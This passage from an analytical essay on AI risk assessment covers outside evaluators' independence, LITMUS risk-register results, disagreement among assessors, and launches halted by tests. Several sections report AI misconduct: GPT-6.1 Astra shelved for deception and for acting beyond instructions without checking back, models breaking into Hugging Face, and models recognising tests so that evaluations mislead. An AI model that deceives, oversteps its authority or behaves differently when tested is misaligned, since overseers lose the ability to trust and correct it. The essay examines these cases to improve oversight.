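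SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to act as a check on Anthropic. METR itself reports that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with comparable ties might have to give up an audit. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded outside evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants the evaluators, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

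The objection about authority is correct. The objection about independence is weaker than it looks, because METR disclosed its ties and published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. Readers still cannot tell whether a reviewer without those ties would have been harsher.

Sometimes the company finds the fault itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal website about computer security, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so its assessment had assumed a safeguard that was partly missing. The company retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Reasoning about how well a filter works will not reveal that it is not running, so the bank should regularly send its assistant a request that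 the filter ought to block.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which weakens the evidence from any test they recognise.

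### Whether assessors agree

Research on risk matrices gives reason to expect that competent assessors will rate the same system differently. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, David Ball and John Watt (2013) asked people to rate hazards in public leisure and travel. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the spread stayed wide even after long reflection and training. Ball and Watt traced much of it to differences in beliefs and worldviews. A playground or a footpath is easier to inspect than a language model, so ratings of language models may well vary at least as much. No study appears to have given several teams the same language model deployment and compared their complete assessments.

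*LITMUS*, which checks a register's entries against published evidence, comes closest, although it deals with an earlier step. The program takes a claim that a risk applies to a use, such as unfair discrimination by a voice-controlled car, and splits it into smaller claims. It then searches the web for evidence on each smaller claim and calculates the probability that the evidence supports it. If more than half of the smaller claims have support, the program lists the risk.

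The IBM researchers who built it tested it on 320 pairs, each made up of a use and a risk. They took 200 from recorded AI incidents in which the harm had happened, and ChatGPT wrote the other 120 so that the risk did not apply. They ran each pair twice, once with the claim that the risk applies and once with the claim that it does not, and did the same with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

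| Method and wording | Real risks missed, out of 200 | Irrelevant risks listed, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| LITMUS, "is a risk" | 4 | 33 |
| LITMUS, "is not a risk" | 23 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is a risk" | 1 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is not a risk" | 0 | 55 |

LITMUS had an F1 score of 0.91 with both wordings, but it made different errors with each. The F1 score combines the share of real risks found with the share of listed risks that are real. With the negative wording, LITMUS missed nearly six times as many real risks as with the positive wording and listed a third as many irrelevant ones. The positive wording better suits an assessor who cares most about finding every real risk, though it produces a longer list.

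How much longer the register gets depends on how many risks apply. Suppose that 6 of the 24 categories in the researchers' taxonomy apply to the bank's assistant. At the rates in the table, a register made with the positive wording would list about 5.9 of the 6 real risks and 5 of the 18 irrelevant ones, so nearly half its entries would be irrelevant. With the negative wording, it would list 5.3 real risks and fewer than 2 irrelevant ones. The test conditions were also favourable, because all the real risks came from already recorded incidents and the invented pairs were meant to be unrelated.

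The property company Zillow closed its house-buying business after its model predicted prices badly. When LITMUS was given an anonymous description of that use, it found articles about highly accurate price models and rejected the risk that the model would perform poorly. The program also treats a lack of evidence as evidence against a risk, so a new danger from agents that nobody has written about yet would drop out of the register. The researchers acknowledge that such a risk may be the most important one to flag.

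The researchers also asked three experts to check 50 records of the program's work, for example whether a passage was relevant to the risk it was supposed to support. On average, two experts gave the same answer 72% of the time. The program's answers on relevance matched the experts' majority view in about 81% of cases. Experts who disagree on more than a quarter of such narrow questions will probably disagree more about how severe a harm would be. The researchers do not regard all of this disagreement as error, since two equally informed people can disagree about which harms matter. LITMUS provides them with the same evidence, and they make the judgement themselves.

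### Risks that the lists omit

Assessors can also agree because they all started from the same incomplete list. For *The AI Risk Repository*, the source of the taxonomy that LITMUS uses, Peter Slattery and colleagues (2024) compared 43 existing lists and frameworks. They sorted the risks into 23 kinds, of which the average document mentioned 34% and the most complete about 70%. Some documents were never meant to cover every risk, so a low figure is not always a defect, but it is a problem for an organisation that treats one list as complete.

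Keerthana Madhavan and colleagues (2025) looked for security gaps in three official frameworks and recorded 136 concerns. By their count, NIST's framework did not address 69% of the risks they identified for it. In a data protection toolkit from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, 80% of the high-risk concerns were unresolved. These percentages depend on which concerns the researchers chose to record, and NIST covers some security matters in other documents. Still, the finding suggests that a bank using only NIST's framework could complete every step without testing for an attack that a specialist would have tested first.

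### When an assessment stops a launch

The clearest recent case of a test changing a decision is OpenAI's choice not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company confirmed on 28 September 2026. It had planned to launch the model in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in tasks without human help.

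OpenAI gave up a product it had good commercial reasons to sell, so its tests were more than a formality. But the company set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to disclose. It also made the decision two months after its models had broken into Hugging Face, when another incident would have been unusually damaging. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision was due to the tests and how much to that pressure. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a release also does not remove the risk from a model that staff can still use inside the company.

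Real incidents may influence developers more than assessments do. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the summer's misalignment incidents. Their earlier assessments had not led them to slow down.

Deployers have stopped projects as well. In March 2024 the US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot after its cybersecurity office concluded that the tool could leak House data to unapproved cloud services. In September 2025 House leaders announced a trial of Copilot with stronger data protection. The House's objection, like those in the Dutch universities' assessment of Copilot, was specific enough for Microsoft to address.

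Amsterdam's Smart Check system, which was not a language model, was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The first version wrongly flagged too many migrants and men, so the developers adjusted the data until the difference largely disappeared. The city then tested the system on live applications in 2023. According to an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* (2025), it now wrongly flagged more Dutch citizens and women, and it was little better than caseworkers at finding real problems. The city ended the project. The laboratory tests alone would have supported a launch, but the live trial, run while the city could still cancel the project, showed that the correction had not lasted.

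In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to advise businesses. In March 2024 journalists at The Markup found it advising employers that they could take their workers' tips and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. Such a finding would have ended the Amsterdam project, but New York kept the chatbot online because no rule made its continued use depend on its accuracy.

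### Paperwork or accountability

Critics of risk assessment argue that it produces documents without making systems safer, and much of this evidence supports them. An employer in New York can publish a poor impact ratio and change nothing. Anthropic wrote at length about its safeguards while one of them had a gap. Staff who spend a month completing forms for the bank's assistant have a month less to test it, and an executive who sees a thick file may assume that somebody else has dealt with the problem.

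There is also evidence that records allow others to hold the organisation to account later. METR could object to Anthropic's reasoning only because Anthropic had written it down, and Anthropic's reports gave the company an occasion to disclose the classifier gap. The journalists in Amsterdam could reconstruct what went wrong because the city had documented its tests and shared them. Without such records, an organisation can claim after a failure that nobody could have foreseen it.

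The reply holds only if the records are detailed enough to prove somebody wrong and somebody outside can get them. A customer's lawyer would learn almost nothing from a coloured square and the words "residual risk acceptable", but would see from the bank's limit and test results that it had run too few tests to support the launch.
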